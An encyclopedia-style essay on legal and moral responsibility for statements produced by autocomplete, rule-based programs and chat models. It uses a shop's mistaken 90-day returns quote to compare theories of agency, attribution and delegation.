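# Tool or agent: who is responsible for what automated systems say

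## Three ways a machine produces a statement, and what responsibility for it means

Responsibility for automated statements is the problem, in law and philosophy, of deciding who answers for words that software produces. It arises with *consequential statements*, which can change someone's rights, money, reputation or decisions. Examples include a price quote and a search suggestion that links a person's name to a crime. Software has no bank account and cannot be sued, so a person or company has to be responsible, and it is often unclear which.

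Much of the debate is about whether to call the software a tool or an agent. People use a tool to carry out their own acts, and they are responsible for the results, as someone who types a libel on a typewriter is responsible for the libel. An agent, on most uses of the word, acts in a fuller sense, perhaps with its own goals or with authority that somebody else has given it. How much actually separates a statement from the person who started the software depends on how the software produces the statement, though calling the software an agent can seem to settle the question by placing something between them. Three kinds of system cover most cases: autocomplete, rule-based programs and generative models.

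### A shop, a customer and a wrong number

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer who bought a $400 item writes to ask how long they have to return it, and the reply gives 90 days. On day 60 the customer brings the item in, and the shop refuses it.

The reply could have come about in several ways. A clerk may have been typing it when autocomplete offered "90" after "you can return it within", and the clerk accepted the suggestion and pressed send. A returns program may have looked the item up in a table without a clerk's involvement, found 90 where someone should have entered 30, and sent a prepared sentence with that number in it. Or a chat model on the shop's website may have written the whole reply. In each case, the customer reads the same sentence and misses the $400 refund.

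### Autocomplete

Autocomplete software suggests words to continue what a person is typing, and the person can accept or ignore them. In the classic version, used in search engines and described in *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020), the software collects candidate completions, usually from logs of earlier searches, and then ranks them. The simplest method looks up the most frequent past queries that begin with the letters typed so far. Google says its predictions reflect real searches, adjusted for language, location, current trends and the person's search history. It also says that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", though a person whose name appears beside an accusation may disagree.

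Autocomplete for writing may have to propose sentences that nobody has typed before, so a log of old queries is not enough. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built such a feature for email by training a neural network on about eight billion English messages. The network uses the text so far, the subject line, the previous email and details such as the date to estimate the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The software keeps a handful of the most likely continuations, extends each by one word, drops the least likely, and repeats until the phrases end. It then scores each phrase by the logarithm of its probability, adjusted for length, and displays the top one only if its score is above a threshold.

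That calculation does not use the shop's returns policy. If "90" scores well after "you can return it within", that is because similar emails often continued that way. The software provider can foresee that some suggestions will be wrong but knows nothing of this email. The clerk decides the final wording by *adoption*, which means making words one's own by accepting, sending or endorsing them. The clerk also has the chance to see the number before it can affect anybody.

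That chance matters, judging by tests that Chen and colleagues ran. About 85 per cent of their models' single-word suggestions matched what the writer had written, but only 32 to 44 per cent of five-word suggestions did. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless rewordings. Still, a writer who accepted every five-word suggestion unread would, more often than not, send different words from the ones they would have typed.

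### Rule-based programs

In a rule-based program the responses follow from conditions that programmers wrote down. The simplest kind appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which give the example of a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The shop's returns program is hardly more complicated. It takes the order number, finds the product, reads the number of days from a table, inserts it into the sentence "You may return this item within __ days", and sends the result. The same order number produces the same sentence every time until somebody edits the code or the table. (Rules written by people do not always put a program outside the category of AI. The Commission counts as AI the older "expert systems" that draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded.)

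Here people fixed the wording in advance. The lawyers Austin and Levy (2025) go further in *Speech Certainty*, arguing that the programmer of such code can be certain of its output because the machine can only execute the rules as written. They say this is true even of bugs, since an unexpected result still comes from executing the written code. They are discussing which computer output the US Constitution protects as free speech, and they offer no rule about liability, but their observation fits the wrong table entry well. The returns program worked correctly using the wrong information a person had entered.

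Nobody in the shop foresaw this message, though, so "certain" is too strong a word for them. The programmer who wrote the sentence may never have looked at the table, and whoever typed 90 presumably thought they had typed 30. But because the system is rule-based, somebody could have foreseen the message by reading the table. Nobody at the shop sees the message before the customer does, and every other customer who asks about the same product will receive the same wrong number until someone corrects the entry.

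### Generative models

A generative model composes new text by sampling from learned probabilities. Developers first train a neural network on a very large collection of text until it approximates a probability distribution over text (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). They then adjust the model's behaviour in a second stage, called post-training, for instance to make it more helpful or to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

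To answer the customer, the model uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. After "You can return it within", it might give "30" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.25, with the rest split among other tokens. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation for the next token. With these invented numbers, one customer in four would read "90".

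Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, but identical questions often still get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the cause to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sums then differ very slightly, which is occasionally enough to change the choice of token. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to a model called Qwen3-235B and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). After the company's engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same, though the model ran more slowly.

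A system can give the same output every time without any person having decided on that output. This matters for a distinction that lawmakers have begun to use. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, published a model statute on automated contracting that covers both "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" systems. It describes deterministic systems as those that always give the same output for the same input, and treats "rule-based" as another name for them. A chat model with the repaired arithmetic fits that description, but no person wrote the rule that leads from the customer's question to "90".

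Austin and Levy rely mainly on the second. They imagine two websites that accept only photographs of plums. One programmer writes a rule herself that publishes any image at least 70 per cent purple. The other trains a model on labelled pictures. The hand-written rule makes more mistakes, with 78 per cent accuracy against the model's 88. But when an aubergine appears on the first site, its programmer can point to the line she wrote that admitted it. The second programmer cannot, because an automatic procedure set the model's internal numbers and their combined effect is too complicated for her to follow. Austin and Levy conclude that the second site's output is not its programmer's speech.

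As an account of who can explain a particular sentence, this seems right. It does less to settle who could foresee the trouble. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's own birthday three times in May 2025, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that such errors are statistically predictable. Their central result compares two tasks: generating true statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model that has been through only the first stage of training,

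error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the misjudgement rate is how often the same model, used as a yes-or-no judge, gets validity wrong. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the researchers expect to be small. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to produce false dates for at least a fifth of them.

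A shop's returns period is a similar fact. No pattern reveals it, although the bound is looser because only a few periods are plausible. The shop can include its policy in the text that the model receives with each question, which should help a good deal, but Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to models that look things up. Both the company that made the model and the shop could therefore have predicted that a chat model would sometimes state a false policy with confidence, though not that it would give this sentence to this customer. No single person fixed the wording, which the maker shaped through training, the shop through its instructions, and the customer through the question. Unless the shop has someone check the replies, the customer is the first person to read the sentence.

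### The same model in a different place

The neural network behind Gmail's suggestions is itself a language model, trained to predict the next word. *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (2022) also starts from similarities between autocompletion and generative systems. A company could use the same model in both the clerk's email program and the chat window on its website. The model would work the same way in both, but in the email program a person has to accept the words before they can be sent.

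Kalai and colleagues think that calling chat models "just autocomplete", as people sometimes do, explains little about their errors, because producing one word at a time is statistically no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The phrase is also misleading about responsibility, because it wrongly suggests that the model works like a clerk.

Mixed designs are common, which further blurs the technical boundary. Smart Reply, an earlier Gmail feature, used a neural network to choose among short answers, but people had curated the list of answers, as Chen and colleagues note. A shop could instead have a chat model write the sentence while a table supplies the number. The systems therefore differ by role as well as by technique, and knowing who wrote the words and who read them before they went out is usually more informative than knowing what kind of software was running.

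### Who the parties are, and what the customer might ask of them

The *provider* makes the system, the *deployer* puts it to work for its own purposes, and the *user* interacts with it. The first two terms follow the EU's AI Act. Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The shop is the deployer in all three versions of the example, and also the provider if it wrote its own returns program. The user varies, since the clerk uses autocomplete while the customer uses the chat model. UNCITRAL complicates the vocabulary by attributing a system's actions to "the person who uses the system" to carry them out. Its signs for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled how it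 operated and who benefited. In the example, these point to the shop, not to the customer typing into the chat window.

With the parties named, the dispute over the $400 turns out to contain four questions.

*Attribution* is the question of whose statement an output counts as. UNCITRAL describes it as identifying the person "behind" the output. Under its approach, a message can be attributed to the shop even if the shop did not know about that particular message, and an unexpected result alone does not rule out attribution.

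*Does it bind?* Even if the reply counts as the shop's statement, it may not commit the shop to a 90-day return period. The reply came after the sale, when the contract already had a 30-day term, so the customer has to argue that the reply changed that term or that the shop may not go back on what the reply said. If either argument succeeds, the shop must take the item back and refund $400.

*Who pays for the harm?* If the argument fails, the customer may still have lost something by believing the message, such as the chance to return the item on day 25. The shop might owe compensation for that loss even though it never owed a 90-day returns period. It might then try to recover the money from the software's provider, a claim that UNCITRAL's model law leaves to other rules. This question and the previous one both concern *liability*, the legal duty to perform, pay or stop that may follow attribution.

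Someone is *morally responsible* for an act if they can fairly be blamed for it or asked to answer for it, and this need not be whoever pays. A clerk who pressed send without looking was a little careless, and a manager who gave customers a chat model without ever testing it on the returns policy was more so. With the table, an employee may have mistyped one digit at the end of a long day. That employee deserves little blame, but the shop may still owe the customer $400.

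### Three senses of "agent"

In philosophy, an agent is roughly something that acts for its own goals or reasons. Philosophers dispute the criteria, but they count ordinary adults as agents and exclude lookup tables.

In law, an agent is a person who has authority to act for another, the *principal*, and is subject to the principal's control. This sense is narrower in that it requires a principal, and it does not depend on inner life. The clerk is an agent in both senses because he or she is a human being who has reasons and answers customers on the shop's behalf.

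Computing uses "agent" more loosely. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a Future of Privacy Forum article on software that shops for people, describes "agentic" systems as ones that complete more complex, multi-step tasks with greater autonomy over how to reach the user's goals. A chat model that can also check the order, issue the refund and book the courier fits this description, while one that only answers questions barely does. Confusingly, US statutes also use the term "electronic agent", which is broad enough to cover the shop's simple returns program.

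Because of the risk in this vocabulary, UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", which might imply that a system has an independent will, and explained that automated systems are tools without legal personality. It left existing agency law unchanged, since the person using a system may well be acting for someone else. The Future of Privacy Forum reports a growing debate over whether agency law should apply to software that makes purchases, so the legal and computing senses of "agent" may not stay separate. For now, a shop that buys a "customer service agent" from a software company has bought an agent in the computing sense, and that name does not give the software authority to promise anyone 90 days.

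## What separates an agent from a tool

Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming an inner life or much moral responsibility. Philosophers usually assume more, though how much more depends on whose criteria one uses.

Applying them all to the same machines makes them easier to compare. Suppose the shop has six. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 65 degrees. A vending machine drops a can when someone pays. Autocomplete suggests words to the clerk. An ordering program checks the stock every night and orders 100 kettles from a supplier if fewer than 20 are left. A chat model answers customers. The sixth is the same chat model connected to other software that lets it look up orders, issue refunds and email the supplier.

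### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) ties agency to intention. A person is the agent of an act if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Roughly, a person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause what they do. Someone who empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of spilling the coffee because they meant to empty the cup. They would not be the agent if the coffee spilled because a friend knocked their elbow.

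This also gives "tool" a fairly precise meaning. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts one action, the movement of a finger, which we can describe by any of its effects. Likewise, the clerk who accepted "90" and pressed send performed one action, which we can truly describe as "giving the customer a wrong number" even though the clerk never intended that. The email program adds effects to the clerk's action but performs no action of its own. The thermostat, the vending machine and the ordering program also fail the test, since they have no wants or beliefs.

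*Agents and Their Actions* rejects the link between agency and intention, arguing that there are inanimate agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description. We do call acid the agent that dissolved a coin, but in that sense anything that can bring about a change is an agent, including a hammer, so this sense doesn't help distinguish agents from tools.

Belief is a harder problem for Davidson. He thought that creatures without language have no beliefs, which would mean that a dog trying to open a food cupboard is not acting. A less demanding definition of belief avoids this conclusion. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) adopts one on which beliefs are states that carry information, have some internal structure, combine with different motives and change in response to new evidence. A dog probably has such states, while a thermostat does not. Whether a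 chat model has them is an open question, so we can't yet use Davidson's test to decide whether it is an agent.

### Predicting by wants and beliefs

Daniel Dennett asked how best to predict a system's behaviour, rather than what goes on inside it. He described three ways to predict it, which he called stances. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature, as one would for a rock sliding down a slope, the example in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, so that paying a vending machine produces a can. From the intentional stance, one credits the thing with beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict in this last way. Whether a system qualifies is a pragmatic question,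 as Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), so it does not matter whether the system "really" has beliefs. Some computers plainly qualify, since a chess program is easier to beat if one supposes that it wants the queen.

The usual complaint is that this makes nearly everything an agent. Dennett accepted that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which "perceives" that the room is below 65 degrees, "wants" it to be at 65 and "thinks" that closing a switch will help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a unity condition to meet this complaint. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. In purely mechanical terms, probably nothing unites those episodes and sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour, but "it wants food" does. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat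 does, so talk of wanting adds nothing. The same goes for the ordering program, whose behaviour anyone can predict from a single rule.

Chat models do much better on this test. Customers may ask about returns in a hundred wordings and several languages, and assuming that the model is trying to answer the question predicts its replies far more easily than any calculation with the network's internal numbers. But it matters which goal we attribute to the model. If we assume it wants to tell the truth, we will expect it to admit when it doesn't know a returns policy, and the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected suggest otherwise. Dung thinks accurate text prediction is the goal that best predicts what a basic language model does. That goal makes a confident answer of "90" much less surprising.

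### Agents at one level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out to do without mental states altogether. They list three criteria:

- *interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- *autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Their example is Menace, a machine the AI researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads used in that game. After a draw,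 the operator doubles them, and after a win, quadruples them. With these adjustments, Menace eventually stops losing.

Someone who watches Menace play a single game can see that it is interactive and, in Floridi and Sanders's generous sense, autonomous, but cannot see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that it always follows the same rule of drawing a bead and then adding or removing some. At that level Menace is not adaptive and so is not an agent.

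The thermostat does not qualify as an agent at any ordinary level, since it only reacts. The ordering program runs on a clock, so it may look autonomous to the supplier, but its rule is fixed. If it revised the figure of 20 based on past sales, the supplier would see an agent, but the programmer would not. Observers disagree about chat models in the same way. During a conversation, the model picks up the customer's name, tone and complaints, and its answers change accordingly, but an engineer can see that it is applying fixed numbers to a growing text.

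This is awkward because agency then seems to depend on ignorance. A shop could make its software more of an agent by hiding the code. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, and that a level that leaves out the code suits people who cannot see it. But for finding out who is responsible when the software states the wrong returns period, a level that also leaves out the shop is a poor choice. The same method can also support the opposite conclusion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses it to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

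### Moral entities that are not moral agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that levels which separate a machine from its designers and users are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. She begins with what she calls the traditional account of moral agency, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
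2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

Johnson grants computers the last four. The ordering program changes state, which causes it to send a message, and the supplier now has 100 kettles to ship. But the program lacks the intending to act. She imagines two men with the same beliefs and desires about a woman, each with a gun within reach. Only one shoots. She says the difference is that the shooter formed an intending to act, and that this came from his freedom.

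Defenders of machine agency point out that some computers, like humans, are unpredictable. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. That seems right, but our not knowing does not justify her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents.

Her other argument does not depend on freedom. A landmine kills a child years after a war. No one was near it and no one wanted that child dead, but the mine is not like a falling rock, because a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers put it in that field. Johnson says that the designer, the device and the user act together, and that all three are open to moral examination. Computer systems are therefore *moral entities*, things whose built-in direction towards certain results makes a moral difference, without being moral agents. (With a colleague she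 has also compared them to people who act on a client's behalf, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*.)

Johnson applies this to a program that breaks into computers and learns to do it better. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, except that they have taken a risk with consequences they could not foresee. Others think such cases can leave a gap in responsibility. On her account, all six of the shop's machines are moral entities and none is a moral agent. The account therefore doesn't distinguish between the machines, but it does keep attention on the people involved.

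### Systems that learn

Most of these criteria are older than today's language models. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) thinks machine-learning researchers are right to call systems trained by reinforcement learning "agents" and not to use the word for image classifiers. His test is that the system produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, because of a process that includes learning, and that this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. That means it takes account of how an output now affects later inputs, and so how well things go overall.

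AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fails. During training it labelled a picture, received the correct label and adjusted itself, and its answer had no influence on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner gets a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions change the situation it faces next. In a common method called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

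R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a system asks a customer for an order number. The question earns nothing in itself, but it makes possible a correct answer that the system already values at 10. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for asking starts at 0, the expression comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate goes up, and the system will come to ask the question for the sake of what follows.

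The thermostat, the vending machine and the ordering program fail Butlin's test because they do not learn. Autocomplete fails because developers train it to predict the next word in existing text, which its guesses cannot alter. Butlin said the same of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But developers now usually train chat models with reinforcement learning as well, and whether these models pass depends on what counts as an output. If a whole reply is one output and is then scored, the training resembles a bandit problem, in which choices earn rewards but do not change the situation. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. If each token is an output, every token changes the input for the next one and the score depends on the sequence, which looks like agency. A model trained on tasks with several steps, where what it finds in one step becomes the input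 to the next, is a clearer case of agency.

Engineers could record everything a reinforcement learner does and train a second system to do the same by plain imitation. Butlin's view has the odd consequence that the learner would be an agent but its copy would not. Butlin accepts this because the copy's learning process was never sensitive to instrumental value, so its outputs have a different explanation. This is a reasonable account of why each system behaves as it does, but the distinction is of no use to a supplier who gets identical orders from both.

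A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023), goes further and suggests that systems which use a model of their environment to look ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung disagrees. He says that looking ahead makes a system more goal-directed, but that philosophers have usually meant more by acting for reasons, such as being able to reflect on a reason and then endorse or reject it.

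### Scales instead of a line

Dung's own account describes a system on five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* is pursuing certain states across many situations and despite disturbances. *Autonomy* is starting to act unprompted and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned. *Efficacy* is affecting the world without help. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and *intentionality* is acting for reasons. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5 for regulators. They do not require human-like mental states.

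The two accounts use some of the same terms but disagree about ChatGPT. Dung says that it lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until someone writes to it, and that it lacks efficacy, because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 version, a 2 for each. They define autonomy as working without step-by-step direction, and efficacy as having an effect on the world, which includes influencing what people think and decide. Their notion of efficacy is more useful for consequential statements, since the customer lost $400 through text alone. Oddly, though, their scale gives a 3 for efficacy to a device with a small effect on a physical environment, so the thermostat scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5. They say the scores are only rough guides.

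The table below applies five of the criteria to the six machines. Where a philosopher did not discuss a machine, the entry follows from the wording of that philosopher's criterion.

| | Davidson | Dennett, with Bennett's condition | Floridi and Sanders | Butlin | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Barely, if holding a temperature is a goal |
| Vending machine | No | No | No | No | No |
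| Autocomplete | No | Doubtful | Only if it adapts to the writer, and only from outside | No | At most, a goal of predicting text |
| Ordering program | No | No | No, while its rule is fixed | No | Barely, if keeping up stock is a goal |
| Chat model | Only if it has wants and beliefs | Usually | Yes to the customer, no to the engineer | Not from next-word training alone; arguable after reinforcement learning | Has a goal, but no autonomy or efficacy |
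| Chat model with other software | Only if it has wants and beliefs | Yes | Yes to the customer, no to the engineer | Yes, if trained on tasks with several steps | Has a goal and some efficacy; may plan |

None of the criteria counts the vending machine as an agent. They differ most on the chat model. Davidson asks what caused the behaviour, Dennett what helps an observer predict it, Floridi and Sanders what the observer can see, and Butlin how the system came to behave as it does. For older machines, these criteria tended to give the same answer. A chat model is easy to predict by treating it as if it had wants, but the causes of its behaviour remain unclear, and its training may or may not have been the kind Butlin's criterion requires.

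### Threshold or degree

There may be no line between agents and tools. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests dropping the search for a canonical definition and treating agency as several dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead identifies one essential property, the ability to model what different actions would lead to. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would call a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that any current AI system has genuine agency, partly because such systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits the ordering program well but is less convincing for a chat model with access to other software,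 which may have to work out what needs doing from a vague complaint.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The graded accounts also set a minimum for agency. Dung, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, holds that something with no goal at all is not an agent. Butlin does draw a line, but says that reinforcement learners cross it gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. The most plausible view is that agency has a blurred lower limit and comes in degrees above it.

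Those differences do not put systems in a single order. Dung says that one system is more of an agent than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with access to other software, 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5 2, 2, 3 and 3, so Claude passes Dung's test against it. But AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on everything else, so neither is more of an agent overall. A court deciding whether the customer gets $400 needs a yes or a no. It could set a threshold somewhere on these scales, but it would have to choose that threshold on other grounds.

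### Agents that are also tools

Whether Menace counted as an agent depended on how much of it the observer took into account, while the matchboxes stayed the same. When the shop gives its chat model the power to issue refunds, however, the system itself changes, along with its description. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and the software it can operate.

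One thing can also be both agent and tool in a simpler way. A sheepdog is an agent by most of these criteria, since it has a goal, learns, and changes its approach when a sheep breaks away. A shepherd also uses it to move the flock. The two words are compatible because "agent" describes how the dog works and "tool" describes what the shepherd does with it. A chat model could likewise pass Butlin's test and still be a tool the shop uses to answer its customers.

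The dog is not morally responsible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from the goal-directed movements of a spider, through intentional action, to the self-conscious acts of human adults. Blame in the full sense applies only near the top of this range. Suppose a three-year-old taps a button on a parent's phone that orders a $400 coffee machine. The child meant to tap the button, so the tap is an action by Davidson's test, if we grant that small children have wants and beliefs. But the child doesn't know what a purchase is and cannot weigh the reasons against making one, so it would be unreasonable to blame the child for the bill.

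Floridi and Sanders use dogs and children to answer the objection that software cannot be a moral agent because it would be absurd to blame it. They point out that a search-and-rescue dog does good without deserving moral credit, and that parents judge what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. They therefore call a system *accountable* if it is the source of some good or harm, and *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. The distinction is sound, but "accountable" is a misleading name for the weaker notion, because it suggests that the system can be made to answer for what it does. The sanctions they propose for software are modification, disconnection and deletion. The shop might well do all three to a chat model that misquotes its returns policy, but none of them would get the customer's $400 back.

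## Acting through another: delegation in philosophy and in the law of agency

The shop could pay the customer the $400, but nobody there chose the words "90 days", so the customer needs a reason to treat those words as the shop's. The same difficulty arose long before computers, whenever merchants sent someone abroad to buy for them. *Delegation* means giving another the authority and discretion to act in one's place. Philosophers and lawyers, nearly all of them thinking of human delegates, have worked out in some detail how a delegate's act can count as someone else's.

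### Authors and actors

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes delegation in terms taken from the theatre. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise or mask, and Hobbes calls anyone who speaks or acts in another's name an *actor*, whether on a stage or in a courtroom. The *author* is whoever owns the actor's words and deeds. Hobbes treats this ownership much like the ownership of goods. The right to possess goods is dominion, and the right to do an action is *authority*, which an author can license an actor to use. An agreement the actor makes by this authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person.

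For Hobbes, an actor's agreement binds the person he represents only within the limits of the actor's commission. Suppose a merchant sends a servant to buy wool for up to £10 a sack, and the servant agrees to pay £15. On Hobbes's view the merchant owes nothing, because an agreement binds only its authors and he did not authorise this one. The seller dealt with the servant "at his own peril", because he never found out what the servant had authority to do. If the servant had only pretended to have authority, and the seller had knowingly settled for his word, the servant would be the author and the agreement would bind him alone.

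Neither rule helps the shop's customer much. Customers have no practical way to find out what a shop has authorised its chat model to say. If the shop denies that it authorised the promise, holding the actor to it is useless when the actor is software. A customer who dealt with a human go-between could often pursue that person instead, but a rule that lets the shop off for what a program said may leave the customer with nobody to pursue.

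Hobbes does discuss inanimate things. A rector can represent a church, and an overseer can represent a bridge, but the church and the bridge "cannot be authors", so they cannot give their representatives authority. That must come from the people who own or govern the church or bridge. He says much the same of children, of adults without the use of reason, and of pagan gods, who held property through officers the state appointed.

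In Hobbes's examples, a human being speaks for a thing. He doesn't consider a thing that speaks for human beings, as the shop's chat model does, so his remarks don't directly address software. His actor needs very little inner life, only words that other people can treat as somebody else's, and a chat model produces those. But his argument does exclude software as the original source of authority. If the shop's chat model instructs the ordering program to buy 100 kettles, the order has an author only if the authority for it goes back to someone at the shop.

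### Spokespersons and royal seals

Hobbes assumes that authorising someone makes their words one's own. Ludwig (2017) explains how this can happen in *Proxy Agency*. His simplest case is a group that appoints a spokesperson by consensus and gives her a message to deliver. When she delivers it, the group has announced something, provided that the group has authorised both her and the message, and that the audience accepts the arrangement and recognises that she is speaking in her role. Most of what makes the announcement the group's therefore happens before she speaks.

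Ludwig builds this on the idea of a *status function*, a function that something can serve only because the people involved collectively accept that it does. A $20 bill, a chess king and a royal seal all have status functions. A *status role* is a status function that people give to an agent, who must exercise his or her own intentional agency to fulfil it. Proxies, like judges and employees, must also accept their roles. Prisoners of war need not accept their role, and their captors enforce its rules.

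A proxy must therefore be able to act intentionally and to take on the job. The clerk can do both, and the ordering program can do neither. Davidson's test left open whether a chat model acts intentionally, and the question is just as open here. It is also hard to see what would count as the model accepting a position at the shop, beyond saying so when asked.

But software's output can count as someone's statement even if the software is not a proxy. A king can commit himself with a royal seal, though the seal is not his proxy. Ludwig also allows status functions to attach to types of thing, such as all the coins that an official mint produces to an authorised pattern, so nobody has to approve each coin. In the same way, a shop and its customers could tacitly accept that whatever the returns program sends is the shop's reply. This is a good account of how companies make statements through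 rule-based programs, since the returns program produces sentences from a template much as a mint produces coins from a pattern.

A chat model has no template, so it has to improvise. For delegates who improvise, Ludwig relies on the autonomy that a principal can give a proxy. Someone who gives a friend power of attorney over their investments counts as buying and selling the shares she picks. They intentionally handle their investments through her, but they do not intentionally buy those particular shares, and may not even know about them. Similarly, the shop intentionally answered its customers but did not intentionally tell this one 90 days.

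Ludwig's friend, however, is a proxy with judgement of her own, and the chat model apparently is not. It improvises like the friend but has only the standing of the seal. This difference may not matter much in deciding whose statement it is, because with both friend and seal the commitment falls on whoever authorised their use. It matters more in deciding how much the shop authorised. People can work out the limits of the friend's discretion by asking what she should have understood from her instructions, but that question doesn't apply to a seal.

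Authorisation also explains who is not committed. A guardian appointed by a court to manage a child's property acts in the child's name, but Ludwig denies that the guardian is the child's proxy, because the child authorised nothing. Similarly, if a swindler copies the shop's website and adds a chatbot, the chatbot can speak in the shop's name, but it does not speak for the shop. Authority can also pass down a long chain. If the owner lets a manager choose suppliers and the manager installs a chat model, the owner has authorised its use without having heard of it.

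### Surrogates and collaborators

Johnson and Powers require less of a delegate. They start from *surrogate agents* such as lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers, who have a personal interest in doing their job well, but whose job is to pursue a client's interests within the limits of a role. Programs are similar in that a user deploys a program for an outcome the user wants, supplies it with information and expects it to stay within certain constraints. This requires only that the program's behaviour be directed at the user's ends, and Johnson and Powers think an artefact's behaviour can be so directed whether or not the artefact is intelligent or conscious. On that account, even the ordering program could be a surrogate.

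They conclude that the comparison reveals a moral agency in computers. This is surprising, because Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are moral entities but never moral agents. The two claims are presumably consistent because surrogate agency is a special kind of agency, in which the desires that count are the client's. Even so, "moral agency" seems a strong term for what the ordering program might have.

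The differences they find are more useful. A human surrogate is often responsible for gathering information and keeping it up to date, so a stockbroker who relied on last year's prices would have no excuse. A program has adequate information only if its design and the person it serves provide for it. If the clerk had seen 90 days in the returns table, where every other product had 30, the shop could have expected him to ask about it, but the returns program just used the number. Clients can also sue a human surrogate whose work falls below a certain standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for computer agents too, perhaps before putting them into operation. That proposal is sensible even if computers have no moral agency, since the people who build and deploy the programs would have to meet the standards.

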